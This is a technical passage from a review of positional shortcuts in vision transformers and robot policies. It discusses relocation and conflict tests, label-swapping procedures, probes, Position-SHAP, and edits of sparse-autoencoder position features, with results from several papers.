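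| A general shape detector with an untrained position vector | Possibly the same label for both shapes, depending on the place | Yes, by as much as in trained places |

These are pure cases, and a real network may combine them. If both shapes were equally common at every position used in training, a positional shortcut can't explain the drop.

When an object moves by a whole number of tokens on a plain background, any effect on the prediction must come from position information. Any other move also changes what the tokens contain. With tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, a 32 by 32 object aligned to the grid fills exactly four tokens. If it moves 8 pixels right and 8 down, it covers parts of nine. A network trained only on aligned objects might fail because it has never seen those fragments, even if it can handle the new location.

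An experimenter can separate the effect of a new position from the effect of dividing the object differently among patches by first moving objects by whole patches, then testing smaller shifts around positions already in the training set.

Small shifts seem to matter little for large objects and networks trained on many photographs. Yung and colleagues tested this on a finer grid of 56 by 56 locations, which gave four or eight steps per token in each direction, depending on the model. They found no pattern in accuracy that repeated with the token grid. But their objects covered a fifth of the image, or about 39 of the 196 tokens in the models with smaller tokens. Small shifts might affect accuracy more when an object fits inside a single token.

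### Robots that reach for the old place

The effect of moving objects is easy to see in robot policies, because the arm has to move to some location. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. With the circles and squares, a classifier can use an object's position to guess what it is, but in these models the shortcut usually runs the other way, and the policy can use the object's name to guess where it is.

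LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. *ManipScope* (2026) points out that the target object occupies only two positions across the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, so a policy can learn to treat an object's name as a position. The test scenes are also nearly identical to the training scenes, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed one aspect of these tasks at a time, including the objects' initial positions. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed completely once the target had moved by more than about 0.2 units, while a stronger model, $\pi_{0.5}$, kept some success up to about 0.4 units. The arm often went to the target's original location, and it still closed its gripper there when the researchers removed the object. These empty grasps are better evidence of a remembered location than the drop in success, which could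 have other causes.

Another cause is that the robot can't carry out the movement. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a policy's success fell after relocation even though a separate component still gave it the targets' correct locations. The paper attributes the drop to the part of the policy that produces the movements, which had trouble adapting to placements outside its training data. Like the classifier with an untrained position vector, the policy had the information it needed but hadn't learned to use it at the new locations.

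Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, reduced this problem by recording where the gripper first closed, whether or not the task succeeded. In the LIBERO-PRO test that swaps the target with another object, five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old location, while $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the moved target in 42 of 200 attempts.

Some of those 42 successes may have come from memorized positions, because in two of the five tasks the target had moved to a place that another task used in training. Excluding these cases leaves 29 successes. A relocation test can therefore overestimate a network's ability as well as underestimate it, and the new places should not have other uses in the training data.

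When the arm returns to the old place, the policy might be recognising the whole scene and repeating the usual movement, or it might have connected the object's name with a place. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object. Three models still went to the original target's place. Of the other three, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training, and $\pi_{0.5}$ usually did too.

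A model can also locate the moved object but still reach for its old location. In $\pi_{0.5}$, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new location, but the arm usually didn't. Zhang and colleagues blocked different routes from the instruction to the movement. When they blocked the route through the image tokens, successful reaches fell from 29 to 0. When they instead blocked the direct route, which bypasses the image, successful reaches rose to 64. The model was already using the object's current location, but the remembered location usually outweighed it, much as the white square outweighed the picture by 3 points to 1.

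The image and the model's memory conflict only after the object is moved. In the original scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, because both led it to the same place.

### Varying the places during training

In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a fixed object location using a real robot arm that puts pens into a holder. The training data for this test varied the positions of the pen and the camera but kept the holder in one place. The policy succeeded 95.0% of the time with the holder in that place and 71.9% of the time after they moved it by one diameter.

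The 71.9% success rate means that the policy usually found the holder and depended only partly on its usual place. A holder that moves by its own diameter no longer overlaps its old position, so an arm that ignored the image would have missed almost every time.

The policy may have learned where the holder was relative to the robot, rather than a fixed place in the image. The camera's position varied in training, so the holder appeared in different parts of the image even though it never moved on the table. No single token's position vector represents a location relative to the robot. Moving the camera changes where an object appears in the image but not where it is in the world, so anyone randomising locations should decide which of the two is the suspected cue.

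Tang and colleagues also trained a policy on more varied data. It succeeded 91.9% of the time with the holder in its usual place and 90.6% after the move, so the drop almost disappeared. However, the new data both varied the holder's position and added recordings from a moving camera, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from moving the holder.

*RageVLA* (2026) uses training data that breaks the link between objects and positions, and gives the policy a list of objects with their current positions. As objects moved further from their usual places, the policy's performance fell far more slowly than that of $\pi_{0.5}$.

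*Grounded Action Model* (2026) kept LIBERO's fixed training layouts and gave the policy the output of an object detector. When targets were moved to places they had never occupied in training, the policy succeeded 60% of the time on one group of tasks and 47% on another, two to three times the rate of the best competing method. A policy trained on fixed layouts can therefore handle some relocation if another component supplies the object's current location.

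## Swapping objects and swapping labels

Researchers use the word "swapping" for at least four procedures. With the circles and squares, an experimenter can exchange the objects' places in the test images, exchange the two labels everywhere and retrain, exchange the labels at some places only, or fine-tune a trained network on exchanged labels at one place and test it at others. The results mean different things, and exchanging the labels everywhere provides no evidence about position at all. (Exchanging position features inside a trained network, as in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, is a separate technique that changes neither the image nor the label.)

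### Exchanging the objects' places

Suppose we train a network on circles on the left and squares on the right, then swap the positions in the test images while keeping shape as the correct label. This is a conflict test, because shape and location predict different labels in every image. A network that follows location on a share $w$ of the images and shape on the rest scores $1-w$, which ranges from 0% if it always follows location to 100% if it always follows shape.

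A score near zero is strong evidence of a positional shortcut, since guessing would give about 50%. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the network may be following location half the time or guessing. It may also have a per-position lookup, with one detector for circles on the left and another for squares on the right. Neither detector responds to the swapped images, so the network gives the same default answer to all of them. Scoring circles and squares separately reveals a default answer, because the network gets every image of one shape right and every image of the other wrong.

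The share $w$ also doesn't measure how much weight the network gives to location. A network can recognise the shapes and still follow location every time, as in the white square example. Suppose location always contributes 3 points of evidence and shape contributes between 0 and 4, spread evenly over the images. The network then follows location on 75% of them. Drawing the shapes more clearly would lower $w$ without any change to the network.

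The red and green blocks of Kayhan and van Gemert were a conflict test of this kind. They ran it on four versions of a convolutional network that differed in how they treated the image border:

| Treatment of the border | Places as in training | Places exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros around the image, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Opposite edges joined | 73.7% | 73.7% |
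| A wider margin of zeros, so that the whole filter passes over every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The last two versions could not infer location from the border, so they had to learn the order of the colours, and swapping the locations did not affect them. Of the four versions, the one with the highest ordinary test accuracy relied almost completely on location.

### Conflict tests with more than two classes

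When shape and location conflict and there are only two classes, every answer matches one or the other. A third class in a third place allows answers that match neither, so the experimenter should report how often the network chooses each cue's label. Park and colleagues did this for texture, and their small vision transformer chose neither label on 2.5% of the conflicting images.

Many studies of shape and texture combine the two rates into a single ratio, the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the ratio hides how well a network recognises either cue. For example, a network that gives the shape's label on 8% of the images and the texture's on 2% gets the same ratio as one that gives them on 80% and 20%.

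They also object to restricting the answers. The most widely used conflict test puts the texture of one class on the shape of another and counts only answers from a small set of classes. If a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, and only cat and dog count, the test records "cat". For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found average accuracies of 20% for shape and 30% for texture with restricted answers, but only 4% and 21% when every answer counted, so on most images the networks had recognised neither cue.

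Their remaining objection is that the two cues may not be equally easy to recognise. People agreed much less about the textures in that test than about the shapes. Testing shape against position partly avoids this problem, because moving an object leaves its shape intact and its location is always clear. But the experimenter still decides how different the shapes are. A network that ignores location when distinguishing circles from squares might rely on it when distinguishing circles from slightly flattened ones, so a result applies only to the shapes tested.

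### Why the training images can't settle the matter

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, put the conflict test in a general form. Each image has $K$ cues, such as colour, shape and size, and each cue has $L$ possible values. The training set is a diagonal dataset, in which all the cues of an image have the same number, for example colour 1 with shape 1 and size 1. The test set contains every combination equally often, and the network's accuracy for cue $k$ is

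$$A_k=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{c}\Pr\left[\hat y(c)=c_k\right]$$

where $c=(c_1,\dots,c_K)$ runs over all the combinations of cue values, and $\hat y(c)$ is the network's answer to an image with combination $c$. The same answers get $K$ different accuracies, one for each cue that could define the correct label.

Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network scores 100% for a cue only if it follows that cue on every combination, and that it then scores exactly $1/L$ for every other cue. For example, a network that always gives the number of the colour answers 1 for every image of colour 1. Every shape is equally common among those images, so the answer also matches the shape in one image out of $L$.

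For the circles and squares, $L$ is 2, so a network that goes by location scores 50% for shape. Guessing would give the same score, but this network is right on all the images with the trained layout and wrong on all the exchanged ones. The same behaviour gives 0% in the earlier test and 50% here because Scimeca and colleagues also count the combinations from training. A network that follows location on a share $w$ of the conflicting images scores $1-w$ on those images but $1-w/2$ over all four combinations.

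Their second argument is about the network's weights. Let $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ be the set of all weight settings that make no errors on the diagonal dataset, and let $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{place}}$ be the settings that get every combination right by shape or by location. A setting that gets several groups of images right must get each group right, so adding images can only shrink the set of solutions. Therefore

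$$\Theta_{\text{shape}}\subset\Theta_{\text{diag}},\qquad \Theta_{\text{place}}\subset\Theta_{\text{diag}},\qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}}\cap\Theta_{\text{place}}=\varnothing$$

The two sets do not overlap because a circle on the right requires a different answer in each. Perfect accuracy on the diagonal dataset shows that the weights are in $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$, but not which part of it.

$\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ also contains many rules that follow neither cue consistently. With $L$ shapes and $L$ places, $L^2-L$ combinations are missing from training, and a network could give any of $L$ answers to each. For two shapes and two places, there are four possible rules: classify by shape, classify by location, call every exchanged image a circle, or call every exchanged image a square. For three shapes and three places, there are $3^6 = 729$ rules, of which only two follow one cue consistently.

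### Colour, and the missing test of position

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on images of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each had three values and all predicted the label. The vision transformer scored almost 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues, which is the $1/L$ in the proof, so it relied on colour alone. A fully connected network did the same, while a convolutional network also used size and shape to some extent. The ranking of the cues hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights.

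They explain the ranking by how simple each cue is, which they estimated by finding the smallest convolutional network that could learn the cue's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Simpler rules take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end in one. In line with this, a colour-following network returned to colour when they retrained it on the diagonal dataset, even after they had greatly disturbed its weights. Networks that followed other cues switched to colour more easily.

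Scimeca and colleagues did not test position as a cue, even in their appendix. Their dataset lists 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions for each object, but they let these vary at random. If their explanation is right, position should rank high whenever a network needs few weights to detect whether an object is on one side. But we can't infer its rank from the transformer's preference for colour, because colour and texture reach the network by a different route from position.

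The method has another limit, which appeared when Scimeca and colleagues used photographs of faces. They balanced age, gender and ethnicity as cues. The networks classified every image with the trained combinations correctly, but none of the three cues accounted for this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another cue, which the researchers had not labelled. The networks could also have learned particular combinations of the three cues. Similarly, an experimenter who varies shape and colour but forgets that position also predicts the label could find low scores for both without an obvious reason.

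### A benchmark that includes position

Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, tested position as a cue, though not in a transformer. Their images show a handwritten digit on a grey background and vary in six properties: position, hue, lightness, size, shape (which digit it is) and texture. For each experiment, they picked three values of each property, chose one property as the label and made another predict it. The remaining four varied independently.

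When position was perfectly linked to the label, ResNet-18 used it as a shortcut for each of the other five properties. When position was the label, the model did not use any other property as a shortcut, and accuracy on conflicting images averaged at least 99%. With shape as the label, accuracy averaged 41% over the five possible shortcuts and was 0% for the worst one.

The result for lightness is hard to reconcile with this. Accuracy on lightness was 31% even with the worst shortcut, and Eulig and colleagues conclude that the network had learned both lightness and position. But when lightness and position are perfectly linked, the training images are the same whichever of the two supplies the label. On a conflicting image, an answer can match only one of them, so a network that follows position 99% of the time should be right about lightness at most 1% of the time. The figures come from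 separate training runs, which may have differed in some other way.

A ResNet-50 with frozen filters pretrained on ImageNet used position less often. When position was the label, its accuracy on images with conflicting cues averaged only 68%, and it often classified by hue instead. A network's reliance on position therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on the new dataset.

Eulig and colleagues also tried two ways of weakening the link. In the first, 5% of the training images had combinations that broke it. For shape, ResNet-18's average accuracy on those combinations rose from 41% to 99%. This is more hopeful than the theory of Marion and colleagues suggested. In that theory, a fixed-place rule still removed most of the error when 10% of the examples were displaced. But their linear model could not search by content, whereas ResNet-18 could learn the digits and get the last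 5% right.

The network could have scored 99% without recognising digits independently of their position. About 2,190 of the 43,740 training images (5%) showed the six rare combinations, or roughly 365 images each. A per-position lookup could have learned each combination separately from those images, and the test used the same combinations.

The second way is a better test for lookup. Eulig and colleagues added three of the six missing combinations to the training set in full and tested only on the other three. Accuracy for shape averaged 76% but was only 28% for the worst shortcut, and position was still a shortcut for shape. Varying the positions of some classes also did not help with a class that stayed in one place. In the circle-and-square dataset, a network could still recognise triangles by their corner if every triangle appeared there, even with circles and squares scattered over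 the image.

### Exchanging the labels everywhere

Now suppose the experimenter keeps the circles on the left and the squares on the right, but labels every circle "square" and every square "circle", and trains a new network. As before, the network can fit the labels perfectly by learning either that circles get the label "square" or that objects on the left do.

The new experiment is the old one with the two outputs renamed. Standard training draws the starting weights for both outputs from the same random distribution and treats the outputs alike. Swapping the labels therefore has the same effect as swapping the two rows of weights in the final layer, and the network is just as likely to rely on location as before. A score of 100% after retraining only confirms that the network can learn arbitrary names.

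Fine-tuning the old network instead of training a new one doesn't reveal which cue it uses. It may learn the new labels quickly whether it relies on shape or location, because it only has to exchange the final layer's two outputs. Without retraining, a network that scored 100% scores 0% on the relabelled images, whichever cue it uses. Unlike this 0%, a score of 0% after the objects exchange places does reveal a positional shortcut.

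### Exchanging the labels at some places only

An exchange at one of two places can create a task that requires both shape and location, provided each shape appears equally often in each place:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | "circle" | "square" |
| Square | "square" | "circle" |

Each label applies to half of the circles, so shape alone provides 0 bits about the label. Each label also applies to half of the objects on the left, so location alone provides 0 bits. Shape and location together determine the label, which provides the full 1 bit. This pattern is an "exclusive or". A network that uses only one cue scores 50%, the same as guessing.

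Adding separate scores for shape and location isn't enough either. Suppose the network answers "circle" when their sum is positive. To get every combination right, it needs positive sums for a circle on the left and a square on the right, and negative sums for a square on the left and a circle on the right. But each pair contains one circle, one square, one left and one right, so the two pairs have the same total, which can't be both positive and negative. The network therefore gets at most three of the four combinations right. Adding a single unit that responds only to squares on the right solves the problem, and a vision transformer's per-token networks can provide one.

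A network that scores 100% on this task must use both cues. It doesn't need a single shape detector that works at every location, because a lookup table with four entries would also score 100%. A perfect score also doesn't show what the network would do with the original coupled dataset, where either cue would be enough.

The even split matters because if the labels are exchanged at only one of 196 equally common places, a network that uses shape alone still scores 99.5%, and average accuracy can't show whether it has learned the exception. Each shape also has to appear in both places. In the original dataset, circles appear only on the left, so exchanging the labels there gives every image the label "square".

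The captions of Yamamoto and colleagues already have this structure. Swapping two objects reverses the correct caption but leaves the set of objects and the set of occupied places unchanged. The transformers also succeeded on new pairs, so a table of memorised pairs can't explain their success.

### Fine-tuning on exchanged labels at one place

The fourth procedure is meant to distinguish a shared shape detector from a per-position lookup. The experimenter takes a network that has learned to name circles and squares in many places, trains it further on images from one place, A, with the labels swapped, and then tests it at another place, B. The new labels should carry over to B if the network uses a shared detector, whereas B should keep the old labels if each place has its own.

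A small model shows how this works. Let $x$ be $+1$ for a circle and $-1$ for a square, and let the network answer "circle" when the score at place $j$ is positive:

$$\text{score}_j = x\,(\alpha u + \beta v_j)$$

Here $u$ is a trainable weight that every place uses, and $v_j$ is a trainable weight for place $j$ only. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the shared and the local shape features. Training at A changes $u$ in proportion to $\alpha$ and $v_A$ in proportion to $\beta$, and leaves $v_B$ alone. The factor multiplying $x$ then changes in proportion to $\alpha^2+\beta^2$ at A and to $\alpha^2$ at B, so the share of the change that carries over is

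$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$$

Suppose a circle initially scores 2 at every location, and fine-tuning lowers its score at A to −2. If 80% of the change carries over to B, a circle there scores −1.2 and gets the new label. If 40% carries over, it scores 0.4 and keeps the old label. Accuracy at B is then the same as for a pure lookup, even though the network has a substantial shared feature. Recording the scores as well as the answers makes the partial carryover visible.

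If the labels carry over, the network has a shared stage between the pixels and the answer, but its detectors may still be separate for each location. A network could have 196 circle detectors, one for each patch, that all feed a single "circle" signal in a later layer. Fine-tuning could reverse the effect of that signal and change the answer at every location. A relocation test can reveal this arrangement because no detector would respond in a place that was empty during training.

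A lack of carry-over is also ambiguous, because the new images fit both the rule "the labels have changed" and the rule "the labels have changed at A". A network with a perfectly general shape detector could learn the second rule by combining shape with location. The outcome may depend on the learning rate and the length of training, so the experimenter should test B repeatedly as the network learns the new labels at A. The tests should also cover distant locations, because neighbouring patches might share a change that doesn't reach the rest of the image.

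Accuracy at B can also fall because fine-tuning damages the network. Damage should move accuracy towards 50%, whereas a complete transfer moves it to 0% when scored against the old labels and 100% when scored against the new ones.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The first results column assumes a network trained on the coupled dataset, and the last assumes one trained on both shapes in every place.

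| What the network can use | Places exchanged at test | Labels exchanged everywhere, then retraining | Labels exchanged at half the places, then retraining | Labels exchanged at A by fine-tuning: accuracy at B by the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone, in any place | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Location alone | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50%, as it can't learn the task at A |
| A separate shape detector for each place | About 50%, with one default answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
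| A general shape detector that it can combine with location | $1-w$ | 100% | 100% | Anything from 0% to 100% |

No single column distinguishes all four rows. Swapping the objects' positions identifies a positional shortcut, and fine-tuning distinguishes purely general from purely local shape detection. Swapping the labels everywhere gives the same result in all four rows.

### Reassigning labels inside the input

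Researchers can change the labels without retraining when they study in-context learning, in which a network picks up a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character for it to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. In many sequences, the ninth character was of the same kind as one of the first eight, so the network could get the same answer by remembering the label or by copying it from the sequence, just as a model can use either shape or location in a coupled dataset.

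Chan and colleagues tested which strategy the network had learned. In one test, they gave it two new kinds of character and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so it could not answer from memory. In another, the examples did not include the ninth character's kind, so it could not copy the label. In a third, they reassigned the labels of familiar characters, so memory and copying gave different answers. Accuracy in this third test was only slightly higher than with new characters.

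Their scoring compared only the outputs for 0 and 1, so a network that output a memorized label would have scored as if it were guessing. Kim and colleagues describe this problem with restricted answers. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used a more direct measure in a two-layer transformer with a small classifier on top. He gave familiar items new labels in the sequence and counted how often the network produced the new label. With 32 labels in use, guessing would seldom produce it.

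These experiments also show why a conflict test can't establish that a network lacks an ability. When a few kinds of character were very common and most were rare, Chan and colleagues' transformer could both remember the labels of the common ones and copy the labels of new ones. A conflict test would show which strategy the network uses when the two disagree, but the network would still be capable of the other. The strategy it uses can also change during training, and some networks relied on copying at first but later relied more on memory. Training on more kinds of character favoured copying, much as training on more kinds of object helped Yamamoto and colleagues' transformers to generalise.

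Reddy also started each 17-token sequence at a random point in a range of 65 positions, to discourage rules tied to particular positions.

An ordinary image classifier receives one image and no labelled examples, so nothing in its input shows that the labels have changed. Swapping the labels for circles and squares therefore requires further training.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested a vision transformer with every combination of fixed or random positions and original or exchanged labels. Bruintjes and van Gemert came close to the position comparison with an altered CIFAR-10 that tied some classes to a corner and scattered others, but they didn't exchange labels. Eulig and colleagues controlled position more thoroughly, but not in transformers.

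The crossed experiment would tell us nothing new if it exchanged the labels throughout the original training, whether the shapes were in fixed or random places. A more informative version would first train one network on fixed places and another on random places, both with the original labels. The experimenter would then scatter the shapes evenly over the image and fine-tune copies of each network, some with the original labels and some with the labels exchanged.

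A network that relies on location would start at 50% accuracy with either set of labels and should learn both equally fast. A network with a general shape detector would start at 100% with the original labels and 0% with the exchanged ones. If the fixed-place network starts at 50% but learns the original labels faster, then it connected shape with the labels during its first training, even though location determined its answers.

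## Measuring and editing position inside a trained model

Moving objects and exchanging labels reveals a network's outputs, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. For example, Zhang and colleagues had to block a route inside a robot policy to discover that it had located many of the objects it failed to reach. Researchers therefore also read the vectors inside a network, or alter them without changing the image.

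Measuring and editing position inside a model can support three different claims. Position is *decodable* if someone can work out a patch's location from its internal vector. It is *used* if altering that information changes the model's answer. It is used *in place of content* if the answer follows the object's location and would stay the same if a different object were there. A positional shortcut requires the third, but most published work establishes only the first or second.

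### Reading position with a probe

Researchers usually decode position with a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of a frozen network. If the model uses absolute position embeddings, the probe is almost certain to succeed in the first layers, because the network has just added a different vector to each patch.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* used linear probes to predict which of 196 places a patch vector came from. It first shuffled the patches' contents and left the position vectors in place, so that a probe couldn't recognise the top row by its blue sky. In two ImageNet classifiers, the probes were 100% accurate at the input to the third block. At the input to the twelfth and last block, they were 8% accurate in one network and 91% in the other. Yet both networks classify about 81% of photographs correctly, and both lose at least 25 points of that accuracy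 when their position features are scrambled in the third block. Someone who probed only the last block would draw opposite conclusions about them.

A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used probes to estimate the distance to the scene in each patch. On a vision transformer with random weights, the mean error was about 0.107, and pretraining reduced it by only 23%. The paper attributes the untrained network's result to positional encodings, plausibly because the lower part of a photograph tends to show nearer things. It leaves open how well the probes would do without those encodings, so part of the result might come from the pixels.

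Probes for content have the opposite problem in a coupled dataset. If circles are always on the left and squares always on the right, a probe for shape can classify every image correctly from location alone. The probe can use this positional shortcut even if the network doesn't, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network's vectors contain the shape. To find out, an experimenter has to train and test the probe on shapes scattered over the image.

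### Readable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe can read with what a network uses. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count between one and ten randomly placed black objects, each exactly filling one patch or three. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images. They then used a linear probe to try to read the count from single internal vectors. To test whether the network used those vectors, they copied them from one image's calculation into another's at the same layer and let the network finish, a method known as activation patching.

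When one image contained objects A and B and another contained only A, copying A's middle-layer vector from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A looked the same in both. The vector therefore carried some information about the total, but the probe predicted the count poorly from such vectors. In the last layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate on object patches, but copying them no longer changed the answer. On the class token, the probe was over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the last layers.

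The poor readings in the middle layers may be partly due to a weak probe, which was trained on about 750 vectors of 768 numbers each. The result for the last layers is more reliable, and the network's design helps explain it. The classifier uses only the class token, so nothing in a patch vector can affect the answer after the last attention operation, even if a probe can read it easily.

A patch's position can be readable inside a model without being in the form the network needs. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* includes a model with both absolute and rotary embeddings. Switching off the rotations made a patch's position slightly easier to read in an early block (88.6%, up from 85.1%), but ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%.

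### How Position-SHAP assigns credit

Bruintjes and van Gemert designed Position-SHAP to measure, as a single number, how much a prediction depends on the positional embedding. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the network's input and the payoff is its output. A part's share is the change in the output when that part is restored, averaged over every order in which the parts could be restored.

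With only two parts, the position vectors $P$ and the image $I$, the calculation is short. Write $v$ for the output when the listed parts are intact and background values replace the rest. Then

$$\phi_P = \tfrac12\big[v(P)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(P,I)-v(I)\big]$$

and $\phi_I$ follows by exchanging the two letters. An image has far too many parts for this, so Kernel SHAP, the method that Bruintjes and van Gemert extended, estimates the shares by fitting a linear function to the network's outputs for many combinations of intact and replaced parts.

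The usual background value, an average over a dataset, doesn't work for position vectors, which are the same for every image. Bruintjes and van Gemert instead treat the vectors of all the places as samples from one distribution that the model has learned, and shuffle them among the places. They then add up the shares of all the entries in the position vectors, do the same for the image, and take the ratio

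$$\text{Position-SHAP}=\frac{\phi_P}{\phi_P+\phi_I}$$

Shuffling the position vectors while keeping the pixels intact has the same effect as cutting up the picture and rearranging the pieces. If patch 1 receives the vector for place 7, the network gets the same token as it would from an image with that patch moved to place 7. Attention doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so the output is the same too. Position-SHAP therefore partly measures how much rearranging the pieces of the object affects a network's output. Bruintjes and van Gemert accept this, and expect some reliance on position for every image because a network needs the vectors to connect neighbouring patches.

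A high ratio also can't distinguish a positional shortcut from a proper use of position. Three idealised networks illustrate this. Each outputs $+1$ for the correct label, $-1$ for the wrong one and 0 when the evidence is balanced. The first recognises shapes that fit inside one patch. The second uses the location of a single object to choose the label, with circles in patch 1 and squares in patch 4. The third decides whether a red block is to the left of a green one, which is its intended task.

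| Network | Both replaced | Only position intact | Only image intact | Both intact | Position-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises shape anywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positional shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Order of two colours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The shortcut network doesn't use shape, but it scores only 0.5 because it has to detect the object before it can use the object's location. The Shapley rule divides credit equally between two parts that achieve nothing separately. The network that compares colours also scores 0.5 for this reason.

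In line with this, the scores on real datasets were low for satellite photographs, where a river can appear anywhere in the image, and high for house numbers, where position is part of the task. Training with random rotations and other spatial distortions lowered the score.

Another paper argues that Kernel SHAP shouldn't be applied to transformers because a linear function models them poorly. Bruintjes and van Gemert reply that this argument only holds when the input contains identical tokens, which position vectors make very unlikely, and that Kernel SHAP did well in that paper's own tests on non-synthetic data. Those test results are weak evidence that the method works on synthetic circles and squares.

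### Checking the score on CIFAR-10-Position

To check that Position-SHAP responds to position, Bruintjes and van Gemert used CIFAR-10-Position, an altered version of CIFAR-10 that ties some classes to one corner and scatters the others. Each image is a 16 by 16 pixel photograph in a 32 by 32 frame. They trained a vision transformer from scratch and compared the Position-SHAP scores of the two groups of classes on the test images.

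The comparison used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the images by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Images from the tied classes tended to rank higher, with a p-value below 1%, so a difference this large would be rare if both groups had the same distribution of scores. The difference could still be modest, since the standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, enough to make a modest difference statistically significant. The histograms of the two groups overlap, so the score for a single image can't establish whether its class was tied to a corner.

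The paper counts eight tied classes and eight scattered ones, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Bruintjes (2026) repeats these numbers in his doctoral thesis, *Learning with Spatial Biases in Vision Models*. In the diagram of the dataset, eight corners have a probability of 1 and thirty-two have a probability of 1/4. The thirty-two make up eight scattered classes with four corners each, which leaves two of the original ten. The other eight corners would fit if each of those two classes were split into four labels, one per corner, such as "aeroplane at the top left". This would account for all sixteen classes, but neither the paper nor the thesis confirms it.

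If that reading is right, an aeroplane's appearance isn't enough to determine its label, so the network has to use the corner. The experiment would then show that the score rises when a task requires position, but not that it detects a shortcut in a dataset where content would have been enough.

Bruintjes and van Gemert calculate the score only for images that the network classifies correctly, because the scores of misclassified images are clearly different and add noise. In a conflict test, a network that always follows location would misclassify every image, so this rule would leave no images to score.

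The measure is repeatable but slow. Six runs on one trained network gave a mean of 0.385 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Scoring the test images took more than 11 hours, while classifying them took about eight seconds.

### Moving position features between patches

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* tested use more directly, by editing position features partway through trained networks. To find the features, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 3,840 directions and used 64 at a time. For a vector $h$ at the input to the third block, this gives

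$$h=\sum_f a_f\,d_f+\varepsilon$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f$ is its strength in this patch, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

For each of the 196 places, they kept the feature most concentrated in one row and the feature most concentrated in one column. Many places shared features, so only 18 to 24 distinct features remained in each of four models with absolute embeddings. The main model had 20, most of which covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns. Each feature was active in the same band whether the photograph showed cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano. The selection depended only on where the features were active, so their effect on accuracy is an independent result.

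To edit the set $S$ of position features, the researchers replaced their strengths and kept everything else, including $\varepsilon$:

$$h'=h+\sum_{f\in S}(a'_f-a_f)\,d_f$$

Without $\varepsilon$, passing the vectors through the autoencoder lowers the main model's accuracy by almost two points, even before any edits. With $\varepsilon$ added back, an unedited network behaves exactly like the original, so any loss must come from the edited features. The new strengths $a'_f$ were taken from another patch of the same image, taken from the same patch of another image, or set to zero. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for three classifiers, all with $\varepsilon$ added back. AugReg and SAM are training methods. The fourth model, DINO, has no classifier to test.

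| Edit | Main model | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Position features from the same patch of another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Position features from another patch of the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Position features set to zero | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Equally active random features set to zero | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

Both swaps replaced the features' strengths with values from elsewhere, so replacement alone can't explain the 24-to-31-point gap between them. In all three models, giving patches a false position did more harm than removing the features.

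The researchers used the random features to test a different objection, that removing any active features would hurt performance. Most features in the dictionary are almost always inactive, so a plain random choice would have made a weak comparison. The researchers therefore chose random features that matched the position features in how often and how strongly they were active. Setting the position features to zero lowered performance by 14 to 19 points more than setting these random features to zero.

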